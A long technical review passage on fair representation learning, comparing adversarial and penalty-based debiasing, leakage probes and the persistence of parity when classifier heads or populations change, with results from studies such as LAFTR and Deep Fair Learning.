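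The results for individual seeds raise a doubt about these figures. On Adult, they show class-conditional equalised-odds gaps of 41 to 48 points, while the reported average is 8 under what should be the same conditions. The probes also recovered much more group information in those runs. Parikh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which also affects several other datasets, though less severely. The X-ray results, with gaps of 1 to 2 points, don't have this problem.

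Even if it works, class-conditional alignment can hide real differences between groups. If doctors diagnose one group later, its patients will tend to have more severe disease. Aligning patients with a positive label then gives the same representation to milder cases in one group and more severe cases in the other.

A simpler penalty did not have the same effect. On the Dutch census data, the researchers retrained the head to equalise the groups' average scores separately for positives and negatives. The averages matched, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 5.5 to 8.1 points.

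### Why a parity penalty conflicts with a class-conditional adversary

The conflict between a parity penalty and an adversary that receives the true label already arises in the representation. Under class-conditional invariance, the groups' distributions of Z differ only through their base rates:

$$P(z \mid A = 1) - P(z \mid A = 0) = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)\left[P(z \mid Y = 1) - P(z \mid Y = 0)\right]$$

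Marginal invariance requires the left side to be zero for every z. When the base rates differ, the term in square brackets must also be zero, so Z contains no information about the label.

The same conflict appears in the decisions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the invented example of a bank that screens mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers repay on time, but only 10% of the young workers do. If the classifier accepts 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, whatever their group, it accepts 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. If it instead accepts 30% of each group and keeps both true-positive rates at 70%, its false-positive rates must be 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

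Allowing a small parity gap doesn't help much. If equalised odds holds exactly and the bank tolerates a parity gap of five points, the true-positive and false-positive rates can differ by at most 0.05/0.233, or 21 points. This limits balanced accuracy to 61%, compared with 70% for the classifier that ignored parity. A class-conditional adversary and a parity penalty therefore conflict when the classifier is useful, and their weights determine which criterion it violates more. A parity penalty fits better with a marginal adversary, and a class-conditional adversary fits better with an equalised-odds penalty.

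Class-conditional invariance generally conflicts with calibration too. Suppose a score is twice as common among positives as among negatives in both groups. If the groups' base rates are 30% and 60%, then 46% of people with that score are positive in the first group and 75% in the second, so the score cannot be calibrated for both groups. This conflict concerns whole score distributions. Calibrated scores can still give equal error rates at suitable thresholds, as Parikh and colleagues point out.

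### When base rates change after training

An unchanged model can lose marginal invariance when a group's base rate changes. For example, a classifier can achieve parity by accepting all the positives in a group with a base rate of 30% and half the positives in a group with a base rate of 60%. If the first group's base rate later rises to 50%, the classifier accepts 50% of that group but still only 30% of the other.

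Parikh and colleagues tested this by training on data with equal base rates and evaluating on data with increasingly unequal ones. The marginal flow's parity gap rose from 2 points to 19. The class-conditional flow's equalised-odds gap stayed between 3 and 5 points, although its parity gap rose from 1 to 32. Class-conditional invariance still holds because it doesn't depend on the share of each group with a positive label. This assumes that the positives and negatives in each group look the same as they did in training, which may be false if, for example, a disease becomes more common because doctors have started to diagnose milder cases.

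An output penalty is equally vulnerable, since it also achieves parity only for the population in the training data. However, a developer can detect a new parity gap from the decisions alone and adjust the thresholds. Detecting a change in true-positive rates requires new labels, which can take years to arrive for a mortgage.

### When the goal is accuracy for every group

Jones and colleagues ask whether removing group information can help when the aim is good performance in each group, as in medical diagnosis, rather than parity. They prove that it cannot if the training and test data come from the same distribution. In their model, an ordinary network encodes information about the protected attribute only if that information helps predict the label in training. The same information then also helps in testing, so removing it discards something useful.

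The proof assumes an ideal network with unlimited data. On CheXpert, the flows removed much of the information about sex with almost no loss of AUC, so real networks seem to encode more than they need. Removing group information can therefore be nearly harmless in practice, but this alone does not make it beneficial.

The experimental results match the theory. Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, using an ordinary network, an adversarial method and a class-conditional method. When the test data resembled the training data, the adversarial method left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven combinations.

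They then biased the training data against one group and tested on the original data. The adversarial method improved that group's accuracy only when the bias affected how the disease looked in the images and the protected attribute was easy to detect. The method helped little when the bias consisted of missing examples or wrong labels, and it lowered accuracy substantially when the attribute was hard to detect.

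### Parity when the labels are in doubt

Parikh and colleagues conclude that invariance is "neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness". They argue that marginal invariance discards useful information when base rates differ, and that it guarantees neither equal error rates nor calibration. They see no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance, though they accept that weaker alignment, or alignment where labels are unavailable, may be useful.

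People who choose parity because they distrust the labels can reply that AUC, equalised odds and calibration are all measured as if the labels were correct. Suppose 40% of the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, but past managers recorded half of the qualified people in group 0 as unqualified. A classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies parity, but its false-positive rate measured against the records is 25% in group 0 and zero in group 1. A classifier that copies the records seems perfect and satisfies equalised odds, but it rejects half of the qualified people in group 0.

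Parity can also be used when the true labels are unknown. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) adopts it for this reason, since its only labels come from possibly biased annotators. Bargh and colleagues describe a similar situation in Dutch public administration, where an algorithm may select people for investigation. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires comparing the make-up of the selected group with that of the population, and Bargh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to parity. They still advise investigators to examine the base rates, because equal selection rates can hide unequal error rates.

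Doubts about the labels are not enough to justify parity, though. Parity gave the right answer in the hiring example because the groups were equally qualified. A moral argument can replace that assumption. According to *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022), parity is appropriate when the decision itself is the benefit and everyone deserves it equally. This argument is hard to apply to a diagnosis, which benefits patients only if it is correct. If edema really is more common in men, parity means missing cases in men, diagnosing edema in women who don't have it, or both.

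A developer who knows how the labels became biased can try to correct them instead. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) models the process that turned unbiased labels into biased ones and trains the classifier to predict the unbiased labels. This allows true base rates to differ between groups, but the correction depends on an accurate model of the bias.

The wrong-label experiments by Jones and colleagues are the closest test of whether removing group information can undo bias in the labels, and the results are not very encouraging. But the experiments measured accuracy on medical datasets whose original labels the researchers treated as correct, and parity may be the wrong target there if the diseases are more common in one group. A fairer test of the case for parity would corrupt one group's labels in data where the true base rates are equal, then compare a parity penalty, an adversary and the two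 combined on the uncorrupted labels.

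## Whether a cleaner representation means fairer outputs: text classifiers and recommenders

Removing all group information from Z guarantees parity, but training rarely achieves this. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) gives a version of the guarantee for text classifiers and notes that zero leakage is "far from trivial" to reach, where leakage is how well a probe recovers the protected attribute from Z. Developers therefore need to know whether trained networks with less leakage also have smaller gaps between groups in their decisions. If they reliably did, a developer could train an adversary, check leakage with a probe and skip the output penalty.

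### Eight training methods on tweets and biographies

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, ran what appears to be the first systematic test in language processing. They used two datasets. In Moji, the task is to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the protected attribute is dialect, African American or Standard American English, which serves as a proxy for the author's ethnicity. In the training data, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English tweets, while the test data contain equal numbers of all four combinations of dialect and sentiment. In Bios, the task is to predict which of 28 professions a short biography describes, and the protected attribute is gender.

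The networks had a frozen text encoder with two trainable layers on top. Besides plain training, Shen and colleagues tried seven debiasing methods:

- INLP and an ensemble of three adversaries both act on Z.
- FairBatch resamples the training data and EOGLB reweights it, both to even out errors between groups.
- Gate gives the network the protected attribute as an extra input, which deliberately maximises leakage.
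- Two contrastive methods pull together the representations of texts with the same label while mixing the groups. One mixes them across the whole dataset, as parity requires, and the other only within each label.

To measure leakage, they trained a neural network to predict the protected attribute from the last hidden layer. For the outputs, they measured the gap in true-positive rates for each class and took the root mean square over classes. The table gives averages over five runs.

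| Method | Moji: leakage | Moji: true-positive gap (points) | Bios: leakage | Bios: true-positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| EOGLB | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive, whole dataset | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
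| Contrastive, within labels | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

The adversaries reduced both leakage and the output gap, but FairBatch matched their output gap on Moji without reducing leakage. Gate, which had total leakage, came within half a point of the smallest gap on both datasets. On Bios, the method with the least leakage had the largest gap.

Shen and colleagues report that the correlation between clean representations and fair outputs is 0.07 on Moji and −0.22 on Bios. These figures come from thousands of points simulated from each method's five runs, and they depend heavily on which methods are included. Across the eight Bios averages in the table, the correlation between leakage and the gap is about −0.58, but it is +0.34 without the two contrastive methods. The individual counterexamples, especially Gate, are better evidence than the correlations.

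### What carries over to parity

Equal true-positive rates are not parity, but the balanced Moji test set ties the two together. Half of each group's tweets are happy, so a group's rate of "happy" predictions is the average of its true-positive and false-positive rates. If ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the differences between the groups in those rates, then

$$\Delta_{DP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert \Delta TPR + \Delta FPR \rvert \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta TPR^2 + \Delta FPR^2\right)}$$

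The right-hand side is the gap in the table, because the false-positive rate for "happy" is one minus the true-positive rate for "sad". Gate's parity gap on Moji was therefore at most 9.9 points on average, even though a probe could recover the dialect every time.

Bios is much less informative about parity, because the professions differ in their share of women and the test set is not balanced in the same way. The unequal base rates could also explain why the contrastive method that aims for parity scored badly there. Shen and colleagues instead blame the number of classes, and they have some evidence. When they kept only nurses and surgeons, the method did well on true-positive rates, even though about 90% of the women in that training set are nurses, compared with 13% of the men. Unequal base rates therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

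In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov fine-tuned a language model on altered training data and measured how easily a probe could extract gender from Z. They also measured the distance between each gender's distribution of predictions and the overall distribution, which is close to the parity gap. Differences in extractability accounted for 25% of the variation in this distance in occupation prediction and 78% in coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to).

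The second figure is the strongest evidence for using a probe to judge the outputs, but it comes from only four kinds of training data. The two that added gender-swapped copies of sentences gave low extractability and low bias, and the other two gave high values of both, so the 78% may mostly reflect this one contrast. In occupation prediction, the two measures did not move together. Deleting names and gendered words more than halved the probe's score but hardly changed the link between true-positive gaps and the share of women in each profession. Dropping examples until each profession had equal numbers of men and women had the opposite effect. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) similarly finds that stereotyped associations in language models and performance gaps between users are often unrelated.

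The clearest test that measures parity itself uses the Adult data. Across the nine training methods that Shkabrii and colleagues compared there, the parity gap ranged from 0.7 to 19.4 points, but the nonlinear probe's accuracy stayed between 78.5% and 80.6%. With AdvDebias, the linear probe's accuracy even rose from 71.7% to 80.0% while the parity gap fell to 6.1 points. The adversary probably received the prediction, as in FFB, so training may have put little pressure on the encoder to remove group information from Z.

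### Recommendation lists on MovieLens

Developers of recommender systems often judge fairness by the representation alone. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, describes making recommendations "blind" to a protected attribute by training the user representation against an adversary. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) tested whether recommendation lists also become more alike across groups.

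Vassøy and colleagues compared a plain variational autoencoder (VAE) with VAEs debiased in two ways. A VAE compresses the list of films a user has liked into a representation Z, scores every film from Z, and recommends the highest-scoring films that the user has not already liked. VAEafrl passes Z through a filter trained against adversaries. VAErel and VAE2adv instead add or remove films in the user's input until the user's group is harder for a classifier to predict from Z.

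The experiments used MovieLens 1M, which covers about 6,000 users and 3,500 films, with gender and age as protected attributes. They also used synthetic datasets of 4,000 users and 4,000 items, with a controllable overlap between the two groups' tastes. All tests were on users who were not in the training data.

For each model, the representation AUC measured how well a logistic regression could predict a user's group from Z, and the recommendation AUC measured how well the group could be predicted from the 40 recommended items. The recommendation AUC was computed twice, once with a neural network that took the list as input and once with a simple rule that found the minority group's share of each recommended item's past users and took the median.

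On MovieLens, the recommendation AUC approached 0.5, or chance, for both gender and age while the representation AUC was still around 0.6. Stronger debiasing of Z made the recommendation lists more alike, as intended, before it had removed all the group information.

Comparisons between models were less consistent. In the synthetic data, the group was harder to predict from VAErel's lists than from the plain VAE's at the same representation AUC. When tastes were fairly similar, VAErel matched VAEafrl's recommendation AUC although its representation AUC was about 0.04 higher. On MovieLens, the advantage was reversed. A developer could therefore use representation AUC to track one method as its fairness weight increases, but not to choose between methods. Vassøy and colleagues add that once the group can't be predicted from the lists, removing more group information from Z probably lowers recommendation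 quality without improving parity.

Some of the difference between AUCs of 0.6 and 0.5 may come from measuring them with a weak classifier. In toy tests where a simple average would have had an AUC of about 0.6, the neural network often did no better than chance. But a weak classifier does not explain why models with the same representation AUC also differed on two measures that need no trained classifier, including how evenly each item was recommended across groups.

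Vassøy and colleagues also say that the representation AUC is always an upper limit on the recommendation AUC. This is true only if the probe is the best possible one and the list depends on the user only through Z. The second condition fails here because the system leaves out items the user has already liked. Their popularity baseline has no user representation and offers everyone the most popular items they have not yet liked, yet in the synthetic data its lists still revealed the user's group. When one group has already liked an item, the system recommends it mostly to the other group. Even a perfectly invariant Z would not remove this difference.

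### Why leakage and output gaps come apart

Leakage limits the parity gap through the total-variation bound, but the limit is usually too loose to matter. On Moji, leakage was still 79% after adversarial training. Even if no probe could do better, this would allow a parity gap of 58 points, while the actual gap was below 10. Within the limit, the gap depends on how the head uses Z.

The head may ignore the group information, as in the earlier example where Z contains an exact copy of A. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found signs of this in image classifiers. Networks trained on balanced data leaked about as much group information as biased ones but were much more accurate on the worst-served group. Removing the attribute-encoding direction from the biased classifiers did not affect their performance.

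The classifier head and the threshold can also turn a small amount of remaining group information into a large parity gap. Shkabrii and colleagues trained their FairSplit method on the COMPAS reoffending data, with four groups defined by gender and age. A linear probe predicted the group with a balanced accuracy of 25.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Averaged over all thresholds, the groups' score distributions differed by only 1.2 points, but the parity gap at the threshold in use was 16.8 points, probably because many scores were close to that threshold. A probe with hidden layers had an accuracy of 35.2%, so the linear probe had missed some of the remaining group information.

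### What a probe's score depends on

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of probe matters. They took face representations from four pretrained encoders and applied LEACE, which makes the groups' average representations equal on the data used to fit it. This guarantees that a linear probe trained and tested on that same data has an AUC of exactly 0.5, as it did for all 85 pairs of CelebA attributes they tested. On new faces, the average AUC was 0.54 to 0.55 for a linear probe and 0.86 to 0.90 for a small neural network. An AUC of 0.5 on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the attribute is gone.

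A high leakage score is ambiguous too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe can rely on task features that correlate with the attribute, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Among the nurses and surgeons in Bios, guessing that every nurse is a woman and every surgeon a man is right 88% of the time, so a representation that contained only the true profession would have 88% leakage. That leakage matters for parity, because a classifier that output the true profession would have a large parity gap. But it would not show that the network had learned anything about gender beyond the profession.

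Kumar and colleagues also construct a case where an adversary does no better than chance but the classifier still uses gender. Each of two one-dimensional representations allows perfect prediction of the profession and leaves the adversary at 50% accuracy. One of them also depends on gender, and training selects it because it separates the professions by a wider margin.

### Measuring a model trained with both constraints

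For a model trained with an output penalty and an adversary, the parity gap has to be measured on the model's decisions, for people outside the training data and at the threshold in use. If the threshold may change, the average and largest gaps over all thresholds also matter. Checking the representation Z requires both linear and nonlinear probes that try to predict the protected attribute for new people. The highest accuracy among the probes is the most informative result.

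It also helps to probe the output in the same way. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) measures leakage in both the last hidden layer and the classifier's final scores, which separates the information that the head passes on from the information that stays in Z. With AdvDebias on Adult, a parity gap of 6.1 points means that guessing sex from the decisions alone would give a balanced accuracy of 53%, while the probes on Z reached 80%. An output penalty could reduce the leakage in the decisions further, but an adversary on Z would still have to remove most of the leakage in Z.

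To judge whether the combination is worthwhile, a developer would need these measurements, along with task accuracy, for four models: one with neither constraint, one with each constraint alone, and one with both. The developer should give each model a comparable tuning budget and use the parity gap on validation data for selection. If adding the adversary lowers the probe's accuracy but not the current head's parity gap, any loss of task accuracy needs another justification, such as plans to share Z or reuse it for other tasks.

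## What remains when the classification head is replaced

An output penalty constrains only the head that trains with it. If Z contains a copy of the protected attribute, a penalised head can close the parity gap by adjusting the weight it gives that copy. When a developer keeps the encoder but trains a new head for accuracy alone, the new head will weight the copy to best predict the label, and the gap can return. This is the strongest reason to constrain Z as well as the outputs, because any head on an exactly invariant Z satisfies parity, even one trained later without a penalty.

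### LAFTR: features for an unknown user

Madras and colleagues designed LAFTR for a data owner who releases features and cannot control how others use them. Their example is online advertising, where one company sells data to another, which uses it to predict who will buy a product. The company buying the data may care only about accuracy, or may want to discriminate. During training, the task head represents the first kind of company and the adversary represents the second.

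For parity, the adversary h guesses A from Z and tries to maximise

$$L_{DP}(h) = P(h(Z) = 0 \mid A = 0) + P(h(Z) = 1 \mid A = 1) - 1$$

while the encoder tries to minimise it. The two probabilities are the adversary's accuracy in each group. With the best possible adversary, L_DP equals the total variation distance between the groups, which limits every head's parity gap. Madras and colleagues prefer this objective to cross-entropy because it gives both groups equal weight, whereas cross-entropy can misdirect the adversary when one group is much larger. In practice h outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its average absolute error in each group replaces the probabilities.

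Adversarial debiasing protects other heads because the adversary sees the representation Z. Madras and colleagues show that an adversary that sees only the classifier's decisions amounts to an output penalty on the current head.

Madras and colleagues ran their transfer experiment on the Heritage Health data, which contain insurance claims and medical records for over 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was age, split at 70, and the original label was the Charlson index, an estimate of a patient's risk of death. After training each encoder, they froze it and trained new heads without a fairness term to predict, for each of ten groups of conditions, whether a patient had filed a claim.

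LAFTR used no task loss here, which worked better in practice, but it kept its reconstruction decoder. Without the decoder, the adversary would have erased information that the new tasks needed. The table averages results over the ten tasks. The equalised-odds gap is the sum of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates.

| How the encoder trained | Equalised-odds gap on new tasks (points) | Probe accuracy for age group |
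|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 24.4 | 78.7% |
| Output penalty | 23.2 | 78.4% |
| Adversary on the output | 24.9 | 78.7% |
| LAFTR | 15.8 | 76.1% |

Once the original classification head was replaced, the output penalty gave almost no protection. LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks and was only slightly less accurate than the other methods. A probe trained on its representations still predicted age group more accurately than always guessing the larger group, which would be right about 74% of the time.

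These encoders were trained with LAFTR's equalised-odds adversary, which also receives the Charlson index. Madras and colleagues report similar results with their other objectives. The theory does not explain the improvement on new tasks, because aligning patients with the same Charlson index need not align patients with the same claims. The parity objective, by contrast, contains no label, so its limit applies to any task. *Fair Representation* (2021) notes that, for criteria such as equal opportunity, earlier methods required the data owner to know the future task and have its labels.

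A limit the owner estimates from training data can also be too low. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LAFTR and five other methods 20 times each. On the Health data, this time with gender as the protected attribute, LAFTR exceeded the chosen parity limit more often on the new task of predicting age than on the original task.

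FRG trains a separate adversary and measures its parity gap on data held out from the encoder's training. It releases the encoder only if an upper confidence limit on that gap is within the user's tolerance, and otherwise returns no solution. With the confidence level set at 90%, at least 90% of runs stayed within the tolerance. The guarantee assumes that the adversary is optimal and that future data come from the same distribution.

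### Deep Fair Learning: a limit for a class of heads

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, which they revised in October 2026, replace the adversary with a penalty on distance covariance. This measure of dependence is zero only when two variables are independent. For a binary attribute with a share p of people in group 1, it simplifies to

$$DC(A, Z) = 2p^2(1-p)^2\left[2E\lVert Z_0 - Z_1\rVert - E\lVert Z_0 - Z_0'\rVert - E\lVert Z_1 - Z_1'\rVert\right]$$

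where Z₀ and Z₁ are the representations of random people from the two groups and a prime marks a second, independent draw. The bracket compares distances between groups with distances within them. Unlike MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the formula has no kernel width to tune. The encoder and head train together to minimise

$$L_{task} + \lambda\, DC(A, Z) - \nu\, DC(Y, Z)$$

The last term encourages the encoder to keep information about the label.

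Shi and colleagues prove that every replacement head h with a norm of at most M satisfies

$$\lvert E[h(Z) \mid A = 1] - E[h(Z) \mid A = 0] \rvert \le \frac{M}{2p(1-p)} \sqrt{DC(A, Z)}$$

The norm reflects how sharply h can change with Z. The proof maps each representation into a space where every head in the class is linear. Distance covariance gives the distance between the two groups' averages in that space, and for a head of norm M, the groups' mean outputs differ by at most M times that distance.

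With groups of equal size and a distance covariance of 0.0001, the groups' mean outputs can differ by at most 2 points for a head of norm 1, but by up to 40 for a head of norm 20. If one group makes up a tenth of the data, the same distance covariance allows differences almost three times as large.

The limit applies to mean outputs. A decision that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs an extra term for the error in approximating it with a smooth head. More training data alone cannot guarantee parity because, under the paper's assumptions, the encoder approaches the best one for the chosen weights, and that encoder may still leave some dependence on A.

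### What happened when the head changed

The reported experiments use a class-conditional version of the penalty, so they are better evidence about equalised odds than about statistical parity. Shi and colleagues trained a small encoder on fixed input features, froze it, and replaced the head with a new one trained for the same task, with one hidden layer and no fairness term.

Each cell in the table gives results for a model with no fairness term, the original head and the new head, in that order. The error-rate gap combines the gaps in true-positive rates across classes. The score gap is the largest difference between the groups' shares of people who score above a given threshold, taken over all thresholds. For a binary task, this is the largest parity gap that any threshold could produce. The figures for the original and new heads are averages over 20 runs.

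| Task (protected attribute) | Accuracy | Error-rate gap (points) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 77.7% → 79.2% → 79.3% | 3.6 → 3.4 → 3.5 | 12.5 → 7.3 → 7.5 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 90.7% → 90.6% → 90.1% | 2.4 → 2.3 → 2.7 | 11.3 → 8.2 → 8.7 |
| Bios (gender) | 79.8% → 77.9% → 77.8% | 15.6 → 9.0 → 9.5 | 6.7 → 6.2 → 6.8 |
| Moji (dialect) | 71.2% → 74.6% → 74.2% | 39.0 → 10.5 → 10.9 | 39.9 → 8.4 → 9.1 |
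| CelebA, wavy hair (gender) | 83.5% → 80.1% → 79.5% | 29.1 → 3.5 → 5.5 | 48.1 → 18.0 → 19.5 |

The large improvements mostly remained after the classification head was replaced. Two small ones disappeared, leaving the error-rate gap on the bank data and the score gap on Bios slightly above the untreated model's. The Adult result is hard to interpret because the untreated model is a logistic regression with unusually low accuracy for that dataset.

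The experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that the benefits of a representation penalty can persist after the head is replaced. They did not replace the head of a network trained with an output penalty, so the experiment cannot show how much more protection the representation penalty gives. Madras and colleagues make that comparison in their transfer experiment.

Shi and colleagues did combine the two kinds of penalty on Bios, using distance covariance within each class at both levels. These are averages over five runs with the original heads, without the term that keeps label information:

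| Penalty on | Accuracy | Error-rate gap (points) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 77.9% | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Outputs | 64.8% | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Both | 60.5% | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Combining the penalties gave the most equal error rates, but accuracy fell by 17 points compared with the representation penalty alone, and the score gap grew. The weights stayed fixed, so the output penalty may have been too strong. A fair test of the combination would require tuning that penalty's weight separately.

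Shkabrii and colleagues changed the task as well as the head. They trained fair features on top of three frozen image encoders, using CelebA with high cheekbones as the target and gender as the protected attribute. They then trained a new linear head on these features to predict whether a person was young, without using gender labels. Every fairness measure improved on all three encoders, and the new heads kept at least 95% of the average precision of heads trained on ordinary features.

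The type of new head can matter too. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on several kinds of debiased features. A method that removed only linear correlation with the protected attribute worked best with logistic regression, presumably because the tree-based models could use the nonlinear relationships that remained. Reuse also needs to be tested for each method. Tang and colleagues warn that FairNVT's task embedding may not be reliable as a debiased embedding for other tasks.

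### Why no representation is safe in every population

All these guarantees depend on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every head in every population.

Only a constant representation guarantees parity in every population, whatever head is attached to it. A head that does not give everyone the same decision must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If it gives everyone in group 0 the same decision, someone in group 1 must get the opposite one. If it accepts some of group 0 and rejects others, anyone in group 1 gets a different decision from someone in group 0. In a population made up half of people like the accepted person and half of people like the rejected one, the head accepts all of one group and none of the other, a parity gap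 of 100 points. Any representation with more than one possible value allows such a head.

This is consistent with the limits for LAFTR and Deep Fair Learning, which cover many heads in one population. In the earlier university example, Z is an applicant's percentile within their own group and the cut-off is the 80th percentile. If a new course attracts only the upper half of group 0 but a cross-section of group 1, and the university keeps the old percentiles, the same cut-off admits 40% of the applicants from group 0 and 20% of those from group 1.

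Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch where the numbers of applicants from the two groups differ from those in the training data. But a change in group sizes alone would not break parity, because parity compares rates computed within each group. Parity can break only if the make-up of at least one group changes, as it does for the university course or when base rates shift.

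Their proof allows arbitrarily large shifts, but smaller ones do limited damage. If the distribution of Z moves by a total variation distance of at most d₀ in group 0 and d₁ in group 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Delta_{DP} \le TV + d_0 + d_1$$

for every head, where TV is the distance between the groups before the shift. If TV is 0.05 and each group moves by 0.03, no head's gap can exceed 11 points.

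For equalised odds, Lechner and colleagues prove a limitation that holds even without shift. It concerns two tasks in the same population whose labels are neither identical nor exact opposites, where at least one task has unequal base rates between groups. No representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and guarantee equalised odds for every head on both. The perfect head for each task would have to satisfy equalised odds on the other task's labels, which would require equal base rates between groups in both tasks.

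### Cleaning the features after training

Some developers remove group information from Z only after training the network. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, point out that the original head then no longer matches its input. Suppose the head is linear with weights w, and the cleaning step removes a direction u of length 1. Each person's log-odds change by

$$-(w \cdot u)(u \cdot Z)$$

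which is zero for everyone only if the head ignores u or Z never varies from zero along it.

The mismatch could be a particular problem after training with an output penalty. If the head uses gender in Z to correct its scores, as Lohaus and colleagues' face classifiers appeared to do, removing gender afterwards could undo the correction and bring back the parity gap.

KINDER avoids this by placing the cleaning step between the encoder and the head during training, so both can adapt to it. The step converts Z into nonlinear features, keeps a running average of them for each group, and removes the directions in which these averages differ. Stronger versions also remove directions linked to differences in covariance and higher moments.

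Mogharabin and colleagues tested KINDER on predicting hospital deaths in MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records. The network was 92.0% accurate with its original head and 80.6% accurate with a linear probe in its place. They interpret the drop as a sign of head mismatch. But only 10.1% of the patients died, so predicting that everyone survives would be 89.9% accurate. The F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, was almost the same for the original head (45.5%) and the linear probe (44.7%). The linear probe may differ mainly in predicting death more often.

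The comparison also doesn't test the original problem, because both heads were trained on cleaned features. A direct test would train a head, clean the features afterwards, and compare the head's results before and after retraining it on the cleaned features. The choice of head had no clear effect on fairness. In the main experiment, an average of several gaps between racial groups, including the parity gap, was 15.4 points with the original head and 22.5 with the probe. Over three seeds, it was 22.1 with the original head (standard deviation 8.3) and 20.5 with the probe.

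### When the new head needs its own penalty

If the encoder was trained with only an output penalty, nothing limits how a new head uses the group information in Z, so a developer who wants parity should apply the penalty again. The developer should also reapply it if Z had its own constraint but the new head's parity gap is still too large. The total-variation bound guarantees in advance that the gap will stay within a 5-point tolerance only if no probe can predict group from Z with more than 52.5% balanced accuracy, which few adversarially trained encoders achieve. Otherwise, the developer has to measure each new head's gap at the threshold that head uses.

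A new population also requires a new measurement, even if Z was invariant in the old one. A penalty on the head may then be a poor fix. In the university example, the old percentiles run from 50 to 100 in group 0 and from 0 to 100 in group 1. A single cut-off satisfies parity only if it admits everyone or nobody. A more flexible head could admit 40% of each group by taking people at percentiles 30 to 50 and 80 to 100, but it would reject everyone between 50 and 80. Recomputing the percentiles among the course's own applicants avoids this, so here the developer should update the encoder.

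The data owner cannot always rely on a second penalty. Someone who receives the features without group labels cannot compute one directly, and someone who wants to discriminate will leave it out. In both cases, any protection has to come from the constraint on Z.
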